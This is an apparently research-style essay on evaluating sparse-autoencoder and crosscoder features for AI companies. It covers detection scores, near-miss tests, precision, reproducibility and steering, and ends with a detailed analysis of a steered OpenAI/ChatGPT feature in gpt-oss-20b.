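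score = (1/M) Σ [ŷ_m = y_m], with M = 14

Here y_m is 1 if text m activates the feature and 0 if it doesn't, ŷ_m is the judge's prediction, and the bracket is 1 when the two agree. A judge that answered "no" every time would normally get the ten random texts right and score 0.71. One that also recognised two of the four active texts would pass 0.8, so the same score is weaker evidence for the label here than in the balanced version.

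Features tend to do well on such tests. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B using crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn one dictionary for two models at once. The features' average detection score was about 87.8%.

For a feature that concerns AI developers, a score like that is weak evidence, because random texts rarely mention AI. Suppose that the ten most active texts are all about OpenAI, and that one random text in 200 is about any AI company (an invented figure). The chance that ten random texts include at least one about an AI company is about 5%. Otherwise, the judge could answer all 20 correctly with either "OpenAI" or "AI companies" as the label. With "technology firms", the judge would get a random text about Samsung wrong, but one such error would still leave a score of 0.95.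 All three labels would pass, although they describe quite different features.

The texts that activate a feature most strongly can also make its label look more accurate than it is. A feature might respond strongly to OpenAI and weakly to any company in a legal dispute, and the ten strongest texts would show only the first pattern. *DECODE* (2026) avoids this problem by sampling texts across the range of activation strengths.

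A single detection score is noisy as well. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features per experiment in two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while varying one part of the procedure at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

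An intraclass correlation (ICC) near 1 means that scores differ because features differ, while one near 0 means that an arbitrary choice, such as which texts the judge saw, changes a feature's score about as much as switching to another feature would. When the researchers reworded the labels, the ICC for detection was 0.82 in Pythia and 0.93 in Apertus. When they drew different texts from the same corpus, it fell to 0.18 and 0.07. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another no more than expected by chance. Detection was still the most stable of the four scores tested.

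Average scores vary much less. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across Wikipedia, GitHub code, and two collections of general web text. The score is therefore more useful for describing a whole dictionary than for deciding whether one feature is about OpenAI, which would take many draws.

Another test, used in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), doesn't need a label. People looked for the intruder, the one text in a set that didn't activate the feature. They found it 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% by guessing. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. If people can't find the intruder among texts that activate an "OpenAI" feature, the texts probably have little in common and no short label will fit. An intruder about Anthropic would test the label much better than one about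 gardening, which is easy to spot among texts about OpenAI.

### Near misses

In machine learning, hard negatives are texts that resemble the target but should not count as examples of it. If the test uses ten texts about OpenAI and, as hard negatives, ten about other AI developers, the labels from the earlier example no longer tie. When the feature responds only to OpenAI, a judge given the label "OpenAI" can score 1.0, while a judge given "AI companies" answers "yes" every time and scores 0.5.

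A researcher can also measure the feature's activation directly, without a judge. *SAEExplainer* (2026) includes a test of this kind, which requires only that a feature's mean activation be higher on activating examples than on neutral ones. Replacing the neutral examples with near misses would make the test much harder to pass.

| Texts | Invented example | Claim the test bears on |
|---|---|---|
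| Other senses of the same word | "The French painter Claude", "the constellation Gemini", "a herd of llamas", "a disk with GPT partitions" | Name detection |
| Other AI systems | "Mistral's chatbot refused", for a ChatGPT feature | Entity representation of one system |
| Companies outside AI | "Toyota's lawyers refused" | Entity representation of an AI developer |
| Invented AI companies | "Quillmar AI released its first chatbot" | Entity representation, of one company or of AI developers as a class |
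| Descriptions without the name | "The assistant made by Sam Altman's company refused" | Entity representation |

In the first row, the context that identifies the painter has to come before the name. These models process text from left to right, so at "Claude" in "Claude Monet" the model hasn't yet processed "Monet", and the earlier text may not indicate a painter. If a feature is even then as active on the painter's name as on the chatbot's, it responds to the spelling. It may reliably detect the name in text about AI, but it can't be evidence of anything more than that.

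The tests with other AI systems and other companies mainly show how broad a feature is. A "ChatGPT" feature that is equally active on Mistral's chatbot needs a broader label, such as "chatbots", but it may still be a good feature. The GPT feature in Gemma 3 27B could well be like this.

An invented company name, such as Quillmar AI, can help test whether a feature represents OpenAI or AI developers in general. A feature for AI developers in general should be active on the invented name, but a feature for OpenAI should not, since the model has no reason to connect the two companies. Activity on Quillmar AI would be better evidence of a general concept than activity on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because a feature could respond only to specific names the model has learned, and the model can't have learned an invented one.

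The most direct way to test whether a feature represents a company such as OpenAI is to use descriptions that don't name it. The descriptions should vary, because a feature might respond only to "Sam Altman". One could mention the company's founding as a non-profit in 2015, another its early partnership with Microsoft, and a third could be in Japanese. If the feature doesn't activate, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may not have identified the company, or may do so only at a later layer. It therefore makes sense to ask the model to name the company first and keep only the descriptions it gets right.

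To test whether a feature represents a stance, which none of the tests above does, a researcher could write pairs of sentences that praise and criticize OpenAI, along with matching pairs about a bakery. A feature active only on criticism of OpenAI would be a candidate, but it might represent the attitude expressed in the text rather than the model's own. Only an intervention on the feature could help separate the two.

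### Precision and sensitivity

Precision and sensitivity measure how well a feature's activity matches its label. Precision is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in cases that fit the label. Sensitivity is the share of all cases fitting the label in which the feature is active.

precision = true firings / (true firings + false firings)

sensitivity = true firings / (true firings + misses)

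A feature can have high sensitivity but low precision when the concept in its label is rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 0.1% of tokens mention AI systems, and that a feature fires on 95% of those tokens and on 0.5% of the rest. In a million tokens, it fires on 950 of the 1,000 mentions and on 4,995 of the other 999,000 tokens. Its sensitivity is 95%, but its precision is 950 / 5,945, or about 16%, so about five out of six firings are on tokens that don't mention AI systems.

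The detection score could miss this problem. If the feature fires most strongly on AI systems, the ten texts that activate it most will all mention AI systems, the ten random texts probably won't, and the label will look perfect. Density wouldn't reveal it either. The invented feature is active on 0.59% of tokens, close to the 0.527% for Gemma's GPT feature, and a feature with perfect precision could have the same density in text that mentions AI more often.

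Precision also depends on how often the text mentions AI systems. If 5% of tokens did, as they might in conversations about chatbots, the same feature would have a precision of 91%. A researcher who measured it there would greatly overestimate its precision on ordinary web pages.

Counting only strong activations may help. If a threshold removes 90% of the false firings and 10% of the true ones, precision rises to 63% and sensitivity falls to 86%. To reach 95% precision without losing any true firings, the feature could fire on only about one in 20,000 unrelated tokens. High precision is difficult for topics that are rare in general text, as most AI developers are.

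Sensitivity has received less attention, partly because testing it requires texts on which the feature should fire but might not. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used GPT-4.1 mini to write such texts. For each feature, they gave the model 15 short passages that activated it and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. They didn't give the model a label, so a bad label couldn't affect the test. They measured a feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it.

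They applied this to 10,000 of the million features in a dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Only 2,061 remained after they excluded features that were too rare or that often stopped firing when the passage was shortened. Most of these did well. But of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about one in 16) fired on half or fewer of the new texts they should have fired on, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

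The new texts might have been poor imitations, so the researchers had people compare them with the originals. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature, people rated 79% indistinguishable from the real examples, the top rating, and only one unrelated. Real examples got the top rating 83% of the time. This is good evidence that the problem was in the features rather than the generated texts.

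Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. Matryoshka SAEs, the type that Google DeepMind later used for Gemma 3, showed a similar decline as dictionary size increased, though the dictionaries tested were smaller. A rarely mentioned company gets its own feature only in a large dictionary, but that feature is then more likely to miss some of the texts about the company.

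These figures may not carry over to features for AI systems. The passages for the Gemma dictionaries came from the Pile, which predates ChatGPT, and each feature had to fire at least 15 times in two million tokens, so a ChatGPT feature is very unlikely to have qualified. The method also can't distinguish a feature that detects a name from one that represents the entity. The researchers illustrate it with a feature that responds to watermelons, and the new texts all contain the word "watermelon". A detector for the string "ChatGPT" would likewise get a perfect score if every new text contained that string. Testing whether a feature represents the entity requires a second measurement, on texts that avoid the name.

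### Features that follow cue words

A feature can also seem to represent an abstract concept when it only responds to words that usually accompany that concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this on features that seem to respond to step-by-step reasoning. They compared feature activations on worked solutions with those on ordinary web text in six open-weight models. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they kept the 100 features whose activations differed most.

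They then took the tokens that activated each feature most, such as "wait", and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. This test was fairly easy to pass, since a small effect counted and the researchers used the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, only 23 of 100 features showed a large effect, and 55 showed no effect big enough to count. In a layer of the smaller Gemma 3 4B, 63 showed a large effect.

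For features that didn't respond to inserted words, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one detected and wrote counterexamples, with up to ten attempts per feature. A text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning counted if it raised the feature's activation above half its maximum on the original solutions. A paraphrase of a real solution counted if the activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

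This is strong evidence against the labels, though such a persistent search might also rule out some good features. Testing a feature for something uncontroversial, such as San Francisco, under the same rules would help show whether it does. Reasoning is also a harder target than a company, since no single word refers to it. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual features selected in this way and allow that a model might spread information about reasoning over many features.

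They also offer a mathematical reason to expect such results, and it applies to companies as well. They treat an activation as a fixed cue plus a part that varies from text to text:

h = a v_1 + b g

Here v_1 is the direction of the cue, and g is random variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. An SAE that penalizes activity reduces every coordinate by a fixed amount, λ/2, and sets to zero any that were smaller than that. The cue's single large coordinate stays nonzero. The more directions g is spread over, the smaller each of its coordinates becomes, until the SAE sets most of them to zero.

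With invented values of a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. If the varying part occupies four directions, its typical coordinate is 0.5, and about half of its squared length remains. If it occupies 100 directions, its typical coordinate is 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, and about 1% remains. The calculation assumes a perfect dictionary and ignores how SAEs learn, so it shows that a bias is possible but doesn't estimate its size. For OpenAI, the cue would be the name, and the varying part would be the model's information about the company's products, staff and lawsuits. An SAE might then produce a feature that detects only the name, even if the model represented much more about the company.

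The cue-word test needs adjusting for AI developers. Inserting "OpenAI" into a recipe should activate an OpenAI feature whether the feature detects the name or represents the company, because the word still refers to the company. It is more informative to insert words that merely appear alongside the company in training text, such as "prompt", "language model" or "terms of use", or to paraphrase texts about OpenAI without naming it. The affiliation feature in Llama 3.1 8B would be a good candidate for this test.

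### Whether a second dictionary has the same feature

If a feature reflects something in the model, another SAE trained on the same activations should find it too. Researchers check this by training SAEs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights, and comparing the directions they learn. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) counts a feature as shared if the other SAE has a direction whose cosine similarity with it is at least 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees and is far higher than the cosine between two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which is typically about 0.016.

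In one study of ten models, dictionaries shared between 44% and 68% of their features. Paulo and Belrose, whom the study cites, found only 30% for Llama 3 8B. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in a separate run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Delisle and Tan trace this to a few extremely large values in the activations, which can make a single direction account for up to 99.9% of the variance. Many different combinations of features can reconstruct that direction, and each training run produces a different one. When the researchers removed the direction before training, the share of top-50 features with a match rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. The problem depends on the model and the training objective. The two Gemma 2 models already had top-50 rates of 87% and 92%, and SAEs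 trained with an ordinary activity penalty didn't show the problem.

A feature for OpenAI probably has little to do with this dominant direction, so the rate for whole dictionaries is more relevant. That rate suggests roughly even odds that a second SAE would contain a close match, and perhaps worse odds for a little-known developer. Jiralerspong and Bricken saw something similar when they trained their crosscoder with three seeds. A broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in Qwen in all three runs, while a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and several narrower pro-China features appeared in two.

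A feature that fails to recur may still be meaningful. Delisle and Tan also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual features often fail to recur, but the subspaces they span mostly do recur. Two SAEs could cover the same information about AI companies but divide it into different features.

### Why a missing feature proves little

A dictionary can also leave information out. SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations, but almost all of that variance lay along one dominant direction. The SAEs failed to explain 33% of the variance outside that direction. Anything the model represents about DeepSeek could be partly in that 33%.

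Simple probes offer a way to check, because researchers train them on raw activations, which still contain the information an SAE discards. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes with classifiers built from SAE features on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE classifier used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two answers.

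The researchers tested whether adding SAE classifiers to ordinary probes improved results. For each task, they chose whichever method did best on validation data and then measured it on new data. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE classifier was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE classifiers also brought no average improvement when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some training answers were wrong, although a ready-made concept should help most in those conditions. Ordinary probes also tended to do better when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

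If SAE features represented the model's concepts completely and cleanly, classifiers built from them should have done at least as well as classifiers built from the raw activations. The results suggest that activations contain usable information that no small set of features captures. They don't show how much of that information concerns AI companies, since the tasks were about other subjects.

Someone who finds no DeepSeek feature could train a probe to distinguish sentences about DeepSeek from sentences about other AI developers, then test it on descriptions that avoid all the names, since a probe can learn to detect a name as easily as a feature can. If the probe succeeds on these descriptions, the model represents something about DeepSeek that the dictionary missed, though the model may not use that information. Jiralerspong and Bricken give a similar caution about features that a crosscoder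 assigns to one model. The party-alignment feature belongs to Qwen, which means that Llama has no closely corresponding direction, but Llama may still have the concept.

### Reading the direction itself

All of these tests depend on which texts the researcher chooses. Two other methods start from the feature's weights instead. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiply a feature's encoder weights by the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. This gives a list of the input tokens most likely to activate the feature, which researchers can compare with the usual list of output tokens it promotes. A detector for the name "Anthropic" might have "Anth" near the top of both lists.

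The lists' usefulness depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the earliest layers had a coherent list of input words, but almost none did after the first third of the model. Coherent lists of output words were very rare in the early layers and became steadily more common, until over half of the features in the last layer had one. The affiliation feature is in a part of the model where few features have a coherent list of either kind, so it is not surprising that the words it promotes are a jumble.

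Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe a residual-stream vector in sentences. One language model, the verbalizer, writes the description, and a second is trained to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training the two together rewards descriptions that preserve what is in the vector. Neuronpedia's developers then found that the verbalizer also gives fairly coherent descriptions of single SAE directions, although it was probably never trained on them and nobody yet knows why this works.

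A verbalizer gives a second reading of a feature that doesn't depend on its most active texts or promoted words. If the usual label and the verbalizer's description both mention OpenAI, that is stronger evidence than agreement between two labels written from the same examples. The verbalizer Anthropic released for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B has given sensible descriptions of features from layer 40, where the GPT feature is, so a researcher could try it on that feature directly.

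Most models have no verbalizer of their own, and one small experiment tested using another model's instead. The experimenter fitted a linear map from Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemma 3 27B on about 800 sentences, used it to map 45 Qwen features into Gemma, and had Gemma's verbalizer describe them. Each description was closer to the Qwen verbalizer's description of the same feature than to its descriptions of the other 44, by an average of 0.16 in cosine similarity. Mixing in some of Gemma's average activation raised the average gap to 0.21.

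The gain is clearly above chance, but it comes from one pair of models and a crude measure of similarity. The features also covered broad and very different topics, such as war, music and cooking, so even a fairly vague description could match the right one. When descriptions drifted, they shifted to closely related topics. For example, a Qwen feature for preparing food became one for preparing mushrooms in Gemma. A feature for AI companies could similarly become one for OpenAI, and the new description would sound just as plausible.

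## The OpenAI feature in gpt-oss-20b and what steering it does

Steering tests what a feature does, while labels, detection scores and test sentences concern when it is active. In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken reported steering a feature for OpenAI in gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's own open-weight model. When they amplified the feature, the model began mentioning ChatGPT when answering questions about photosynthesis and language learning.

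The researchers found the feature by comparing gpt-oss-20b with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. They wanted a method that would reveal differences between any two models, including ones nobody had thought to test for, and weren't looking for features about AI developers.

### One dictionary for two models

Two SAEs trained separately would produce two lists of features and no guide to which ones correspond, so the researchers used a crosscoder, which has one list for both models. Let x_A be the residual-stream vector from gpt-oss-20b, and x_B the vector from DeepSeek's model at the same point in the same text. Leaving out the offsets, a standard crosscoder computes

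f = TopK((E_A x_A + E_B x_B) / 2)

x_A' = D_A f

x_B' = D_B f

The first line averages the outputs of two encoders, E_A and E_B, and keeps only the strongest entries, about 200 per token in this experiment. The other two lines rebuild each model's vector from the same list f. A feature therefore has one strength at each token but two directions, one in each model. If those directions have lengths a and b, the ratio

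r = a / (a + b)

shows how unevenly the two models depend on the feature. A value near 0.5 means that both use it, and a value near 1 means that only the first model does.

Standard crosscoders rarely produce r values very close to 1, because training rewards features that help reconstruct both vectors. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the 500 most Llama-specific features averaged an r of only 0.89.

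A crosscoder can also make the opposite mistake and assign a shared concept to one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied this in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Their first crosscoder used a penalty that grew with each feature's activity and the length of its directions. This penalty could shrink a feature's direction in the base model to zero even when the base model partly represented the concept. The crosscoder could also represent a shared concept with a chat-only feature in the chat model and a combination of other features in the base model. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model had one of these problems. A crosscoder that kept a fixed number of the strongest features, with no penalty, largely avoided both.

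Jiralerspong and Bricken used the version without the penalty and reserved part of the dictionary for each model. Of its 131,072 features, 5% are reserved for gpt-oss-20b, 5% are reserved for DeepSeek's model, and 90% are shared. A feature reserved for gpt-oss-20b depends only on that model's activations and has no direction in the other model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post by the same two researchers, compares the standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has to translate every word, and so would translate the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". The reserved parts are like separate lists of words that have no good translation.

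This design makes r equal to 1 for every gpt-oss feature in the reserved part, so r is no longer evidence of whether DeepSeek's model also has the concept. The researchers also tested the design on artificial data, where they knew which concepts the two models shared. The design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also misclassified more of the shared ones.

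They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of vectors, each with one vector from layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b and one from layer 16 of DeepSeek's model. Half of the text came from web pages and half from the 2023 chat logs in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The models split text into tokens differently. For example, one might treat "1989" as a single token, while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers' program extends the shorter piece until both cover the same text, then pairs the vectors at the last token of each. This worked on 991 of 1,000 sample texts.

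### From 6,533 features to two

The part reserved for gpt-oss-20b had 6,533 features, or 6,554 according to the paper's table of settings. All but one were active during training. Claude 4.1 Opus, an Anthropic model, labelled the features from their most active texts, and 5,455 of them had a detection score above 0.8. Since that was still too many to study by hand, the researchers asked Claude to flag the important ones, which left 276. Of these, they presented two, the OpenAI feature and one that makes the model refuse to reproduce copyrighted text.

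The researchers chose these two because they had the clearest labels and steering effects, so they are not typical of the 276.

Claude was told to flag features related to harmful or otherwise concerning content, such as discrimination, censorship, violence or security vulnerabilities. The 276 flagged features included 46 for hacking tools, 44 for sexual content and 41 for violence. Claude could easily have left a feature for Google or Anthropic unflagged, since a company's name isn't harmful. If both models represent such a company in similar ways, its feature would probably be among the 117,964 shared ones, which this search skipped. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how many AI developers have a feature in gpt-oss-20b.

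The researchers repeated their runs with different random seeds only on Llama and Qwen, so it's unclear how reliably the method would find the OpenAI feature again. In their post for Anthropic, they describe the copyright feature but not the OpenAI one.

### Amplifying the feature

Jiralerspong and Bricken report that gpt-oss-20b asserts that it is ChatGPT when the OpenAI feature is amplified, and they call it a "ChatGPT identity" feature. The texts that activate it most refer to OpenAI, and Claude's label for it is "References to OpenAI being described as a non-profit research organization or company." From the label alone, one would expect a feature for facts about a company, and amplifying it might make the model talk about OpenAI's research or legal structure rather than its own identity.

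Their steering formula is

x' = x + α · s_max · d

Here x is the residual-stream vector at a token, d is the feature's direction in gpt-oss-20b, and s_max is the feature's highest strength anywhere in the training data. The researchers choose α and apply the change at every token. Setting α = 1 adds the feature at strength s_max, and a negative α subtracts it. In ordinary text the feature is presumably inactive on most tokens, so at α = 4 the model processes even a question about plants with the feature added to every token at four times s_max, a condition it would not have encountered in training.

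They tested the feature on 30 everyday prompts, such as requests to explain photosynthesis or list the benefits of exercise, with α between −4 and 4. The model could write up to 1,000 tokens. Claude then rated how often each response mentioned GPT or ChatGPT, from 1 (never) to 5 (six or more times), and how coherent it was, from 1 (unreadable) to 5.

Jiralerspong and Bricken write in the main text that steering had a "strong and specific effect" on ChatGPT identity. Their appendix reports that amplification makes the model mention GPT or ChatGPT reliably, but only after its output has become less coherent. The appendix also calls the feature a "GPT mention" feature. That name is closer to what they measured, because a response can mention ChatGPT six times without claiming to be ChatGPT, while a response that makes the claim once can score only 2.

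The appendix quotes three of the steered responses at length. With α = 4, the model starts to plan an answer about photosynthesis, then writes that the user says "You are ChatGPT, a large language model", and keeps repeating this. It does the same on a question about learning languages. With α = 3, on a question about technology and communication, the sentence continues with "trained by OpenAI" and a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends.

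In all three, the model attributes the sentence to the user and addresses it to "you" rather than making a first-person claim, though the users had asked about plants, languages and technology. Together with the knowledge cutoff, this looks like a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation to tell the model what it is and how to behave. The researchers also had Claude count mentions of a "policy", because the model tended to bring up usage policies alongside ChatGPT. Those mentions would also fit a system prompt.

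Repetition also affects the score. The photosynthesis response contains the phrase well over six times, so it should receive the highest rating for mentions. A model stuck in a loop gets the same rating as one that gives a sensible answer and mentions ChatGPT repeatedly.

The copyright feature has a visible effect at much lower strengths. With α = 0.8, below the natural maximum, gpt-oss-20b considered whether an explanation of photosynthesis might be under copyright, decided that a summary was allowed, and gave a normal answer. The feature affected the model's reasoning while the text still made sense. None of the three printed responses for the OpenAI feature shows a similar effect.

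The test also can't show what suppressing the feature does. The researchers chose prompts that shouldn't lead to any mention of ChatGPT, so ratings without steering should already be at or near 1, and subtracting the feature can't lower them. Suppressing the feature and asking the model which company made it would have been more informative. If the answer changed from OpenAI to something else while the text stayed coherent, that would be good evidence that the model uses the feature to identify itself.

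### What a perfect exclusivity score means

To check whether a feature really belongs to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They train a separate map, a matrix and an offset, that converts one model's activations into the other's as accurately as possible. They use it to convert the feature's direction, then steer each model with its own version. The prompts are open-ended, such as "What's on your mind?", and the steering strengths run from 0 to 10. Claude rates how similar the effects are, from 1 for completely different to 5 for nearly identical, and

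exclusivity = 6 − similarity

The OpenAI feature scored 5, the maximum. The researchers also report that steering DeepSeek's model with the corresponding feature barely changed how often the model mentioned GPT.

A high exclusivity score can mean that the map converted the direction poorly. The paper gives the example of a Llama feature for floating islands. With enough steering, Llama describes itself as a floating island resort, while Qwen repeats that "the user is the user". Claude rated the effects completely different, which gives an exclusivity of 5. But Qwen surely has some representation of islands, and the converted direction may not have pointed to it.

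Many other features with the maximum score are just as hard to explain as real differences between models. In a random sample from the Llama and Qwen comparison, the features exclusive to Llama include ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and those exclusive to Qwen include ones for leap years and marriage customs. In the comparison with gpt-oss-20b, the researchers found similar features for jailbreaking, violence and medical topics in both reserved parts. A concept that both models have should be in the shared part, so they regard these features as probable false positives.

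A score of 5 is therefore weak evidence that gpt-oss-20b represents OpenAI in a special way. The researchers say that exclusivity concerns only the direction, and DeepSeek's model very probably has information about OpenAI too. The feature might reflect training that gave OpenAI's name an unusual role in gpt-oss-20b, but Anthropic notes that the method does not determine where any of the features in the study come from.

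### A Qwen model that names OpenAI

Another example used to explain the exclusivity score, a Llama feature labelled "Question-and-answer dialogue patterns", is directly relevant to the OpenAI feature. Amplifying this feature in Llama mostly made it report that it was functioning normally. The researchers then converted the direction for Qwen3 8B and asked it "What's on your mind?" Without steering, Qwen called itself a virtual assistant. At strength 3, it described itself in fluent English as "a large language model trained by OpenAI".

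Alibaba trained Qwen, and neither the feature's label nor Llama's responses concern OpenAI. In a second example, which involves a Llama feature for punctuation, Claude quotes the same claim from Qwen when explaining its rating, but the responses printed there don't include it.

The first example works as a control for the OpenAI feature, though Jiralerspong and Bricken don't present either example as one. If steering with a direction that has no apparent connection to OpenAI can make a model say that OpenAI trained it, this output alone doesn't show that a direction represents OpenAI. One plausible explanation is that the steering disturbed Qwen enough that it fell back on a stock description of a chatbot, which would often name OpenAI because much of the chatbot text online comes from ChatGPT. This would be a case of identity confusion, in which a model claims to come from another developer.

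How much the control weakens the inference depends on how often unrelated directions have the same effect. The evidence can be expressed as a ratio:

P(mentions of GPT, if the direction represents OpenAI) / P(mentions of GPT, if it doesn't)

The paper doesn't report how often steering with other features makes gpt-oss-20b mention GPT, so the figures here are invented. Suppose steering with a direction for OpenAI made the model mention GPT 90% of the time. If unrelated directions did so 5% of the time, the ratio would be 18, and the steering result would be strong evidence that the feature represents OpenAI. If they did so 45% of the time, the ratio would be only 2, and the evidence would be much weaker.

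The true figure is probably closer to 5% for the prompts that Jiralerspong and Bricken used. Unlike a question about photosynthesis, "What's on your mind?" invites a chatbot to describe itself. They also report reliable mentions across 30 prompts, while the Qwen example is a single response. But at α = 4 the model might abandon the question whichever feature they amplified, and then write something closer to a stock description than to an answer. The test with DeepSeek's model doesn't settle this because it changed both the model and the direction. A better control would be to steer gpt-oss-20b with a few hundred other features, on the same prompts and at the same strengths, and count how often ChatGPT appears.

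### Steering in Llama 3.1

A replication on another open model shows how much steering results can vary. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses Llama 3.1 8B to repeat some of Templeton and colleagues' experiments, with an SAE of about 32,000 features at every layer. The paper's steering coefficients multiply the feature's own activation, so they aren't comparable with α.

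Steering worked well with some features. One in layer 18, labelled as mentions of coffee and related terms, was active on words for coffee in English, German and Japanese. When it was steered with a coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. With a coefficient of −2, the model no longer named coffee when prompted about which part of a Swedish breakfast comes mainly from Brazil. Steering with a more abstract feature for regret and mourning made the model respond sadly even to a prompt about the best thing that had ever happened to it.

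A tennis feature was less predictable. Given the prompt "My favorite sport is", the model normally answered baseball. With a coefficient of 1, it switched to soccer and also mentioned basketball, but not tennis. It wrote about tennis only with a coefficient of 2, and then went on to other sports. Someone who had tried only the lower value might have concluded that the feature was for ball games. Similarly, someone who tested the OpenAI feature only at strengths where the text was still coherent might have concluded that it had little to do with ChatGPT.

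Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to cause chaotic output in early layers and had little influence in late ones. The gpt-oss-20b feature comes from a middle layer, so a poor choice of layer probably doesn't explain the incoherent text.

Feature labels were a poor guide to what steering would do. Llama had three features labelled "references to coffee", in layers 6, 19 and 29, which differed in the words that activated them and in their effects on the output. The one in layer 29 responded to the letters "coff". It was active on "coffin", and when Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. If they had tested the feature only on prompts about drinks, steering would probably have seemed to confirm the label.

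In the casket result, suppressing the feature removed a word, but the model could still refer to the same object. A feature that only promotes the name "OpenAI" should behave similarly. With that feature suppressed, a model asked who makes ChatGPT might describe the company as Sam Altman's without naming it.

Ronge and colleagues also point out a gap in the usual way of finding safe steering strengths. Earlier Anthropic work identified a "sweet spot", a range of strengths at which a model still does well on a general knowledge test, but a model would also do well if steering had hardly any effect. In a useful range, the feature has its expected effect and the text still makes sense. The results for the OpenAI feature suggest that its useful range is very narrow or doesn't exist.

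Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. Their results show that features that steer badly are easy to find, but not how common they are. They also used different SAEs and a different model, so the failures may not carry over to gpt-oss-20b.

### A company, an identity or a phrase

The OpenAI feature has at least three possible interpretations. It may represent the company, be part of how the model represents itself, or mainly promote certain words.

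The feature's label and the texts that activate it suggest that it represents OpenAI the company. But the steered responses contain nothing about OpenAI as an organisation except that it trained ChatGPT. Steering with the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude keep talking about the bridge, so by analogy, steering with a feature for OpenAI should produce text about its research, founders or non-profit status, at least at moderate strengths.

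The researchers' name for the feature reflects the second interpretation. Such a feature could still get a label about a non-profit, because chatbots in the 2023 logs often explained who had made them, and some probably described the company. A feature active in these passages could concern OpenAI or the chatbot's account of itself. The second interpretation also explains why the steered model mentions ChatGPT more than it discusses OpenAI. However, in the three printed responses the model is quoting an instruction to "you", which is weaker evidence than a coherent statement about itself would be.

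The third interpretation fits the strengths at which the effect appears. Steering multiplies the feature's direct contribution to the scores of the words it promotes:

change in a word's score = α · s_max · (u · d)

where u is the word's row in the output matrix U. Suppose that each unit of the feature adds only 0.05 to the score of "ChatGPT", an invented figure. The researchers give about 15 as a typical maximum strength. If later layers passed the change on unaltered, α = 1 would raise the score by 0.75, and "ChatGPT" would become about twice as likely relative to words that the feature doesn't affect. At α = 4 the score would rise by 3, making it about 20 times as likely. A slight preference for a word could therefore dominate the output under strong steering. Once the model has written the phrase a few times, the repetition in the text makes another repetition more likely.

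The feature could also do more than one of these things. A direction that represents the company might promote its name as well, and in the middle of a model there is plenty of room for later layers to use it for both. Further tests could show which role matters most:

| Test | If it represents the company | If it is part of the model's identity | If it promotes certain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on a description of OpenAI without its name | High | Low | Low |
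| Activation when the model describes itself without naming ChatGPT or OpenAI | Low | High | Low |
| Suppression, with a question about who founded OpenAI | The answer gets worse | Little change | Little change, unless the answer needs those words |
| Suppression, with a question about who made the model | May lose facts about the developer | The answer changes | The model describes OpenAI without naming it |
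| Mild amplification, with a question about AI companies | More facts about OpenAI | More statements about the model itself | The names appear more often, with little new information |

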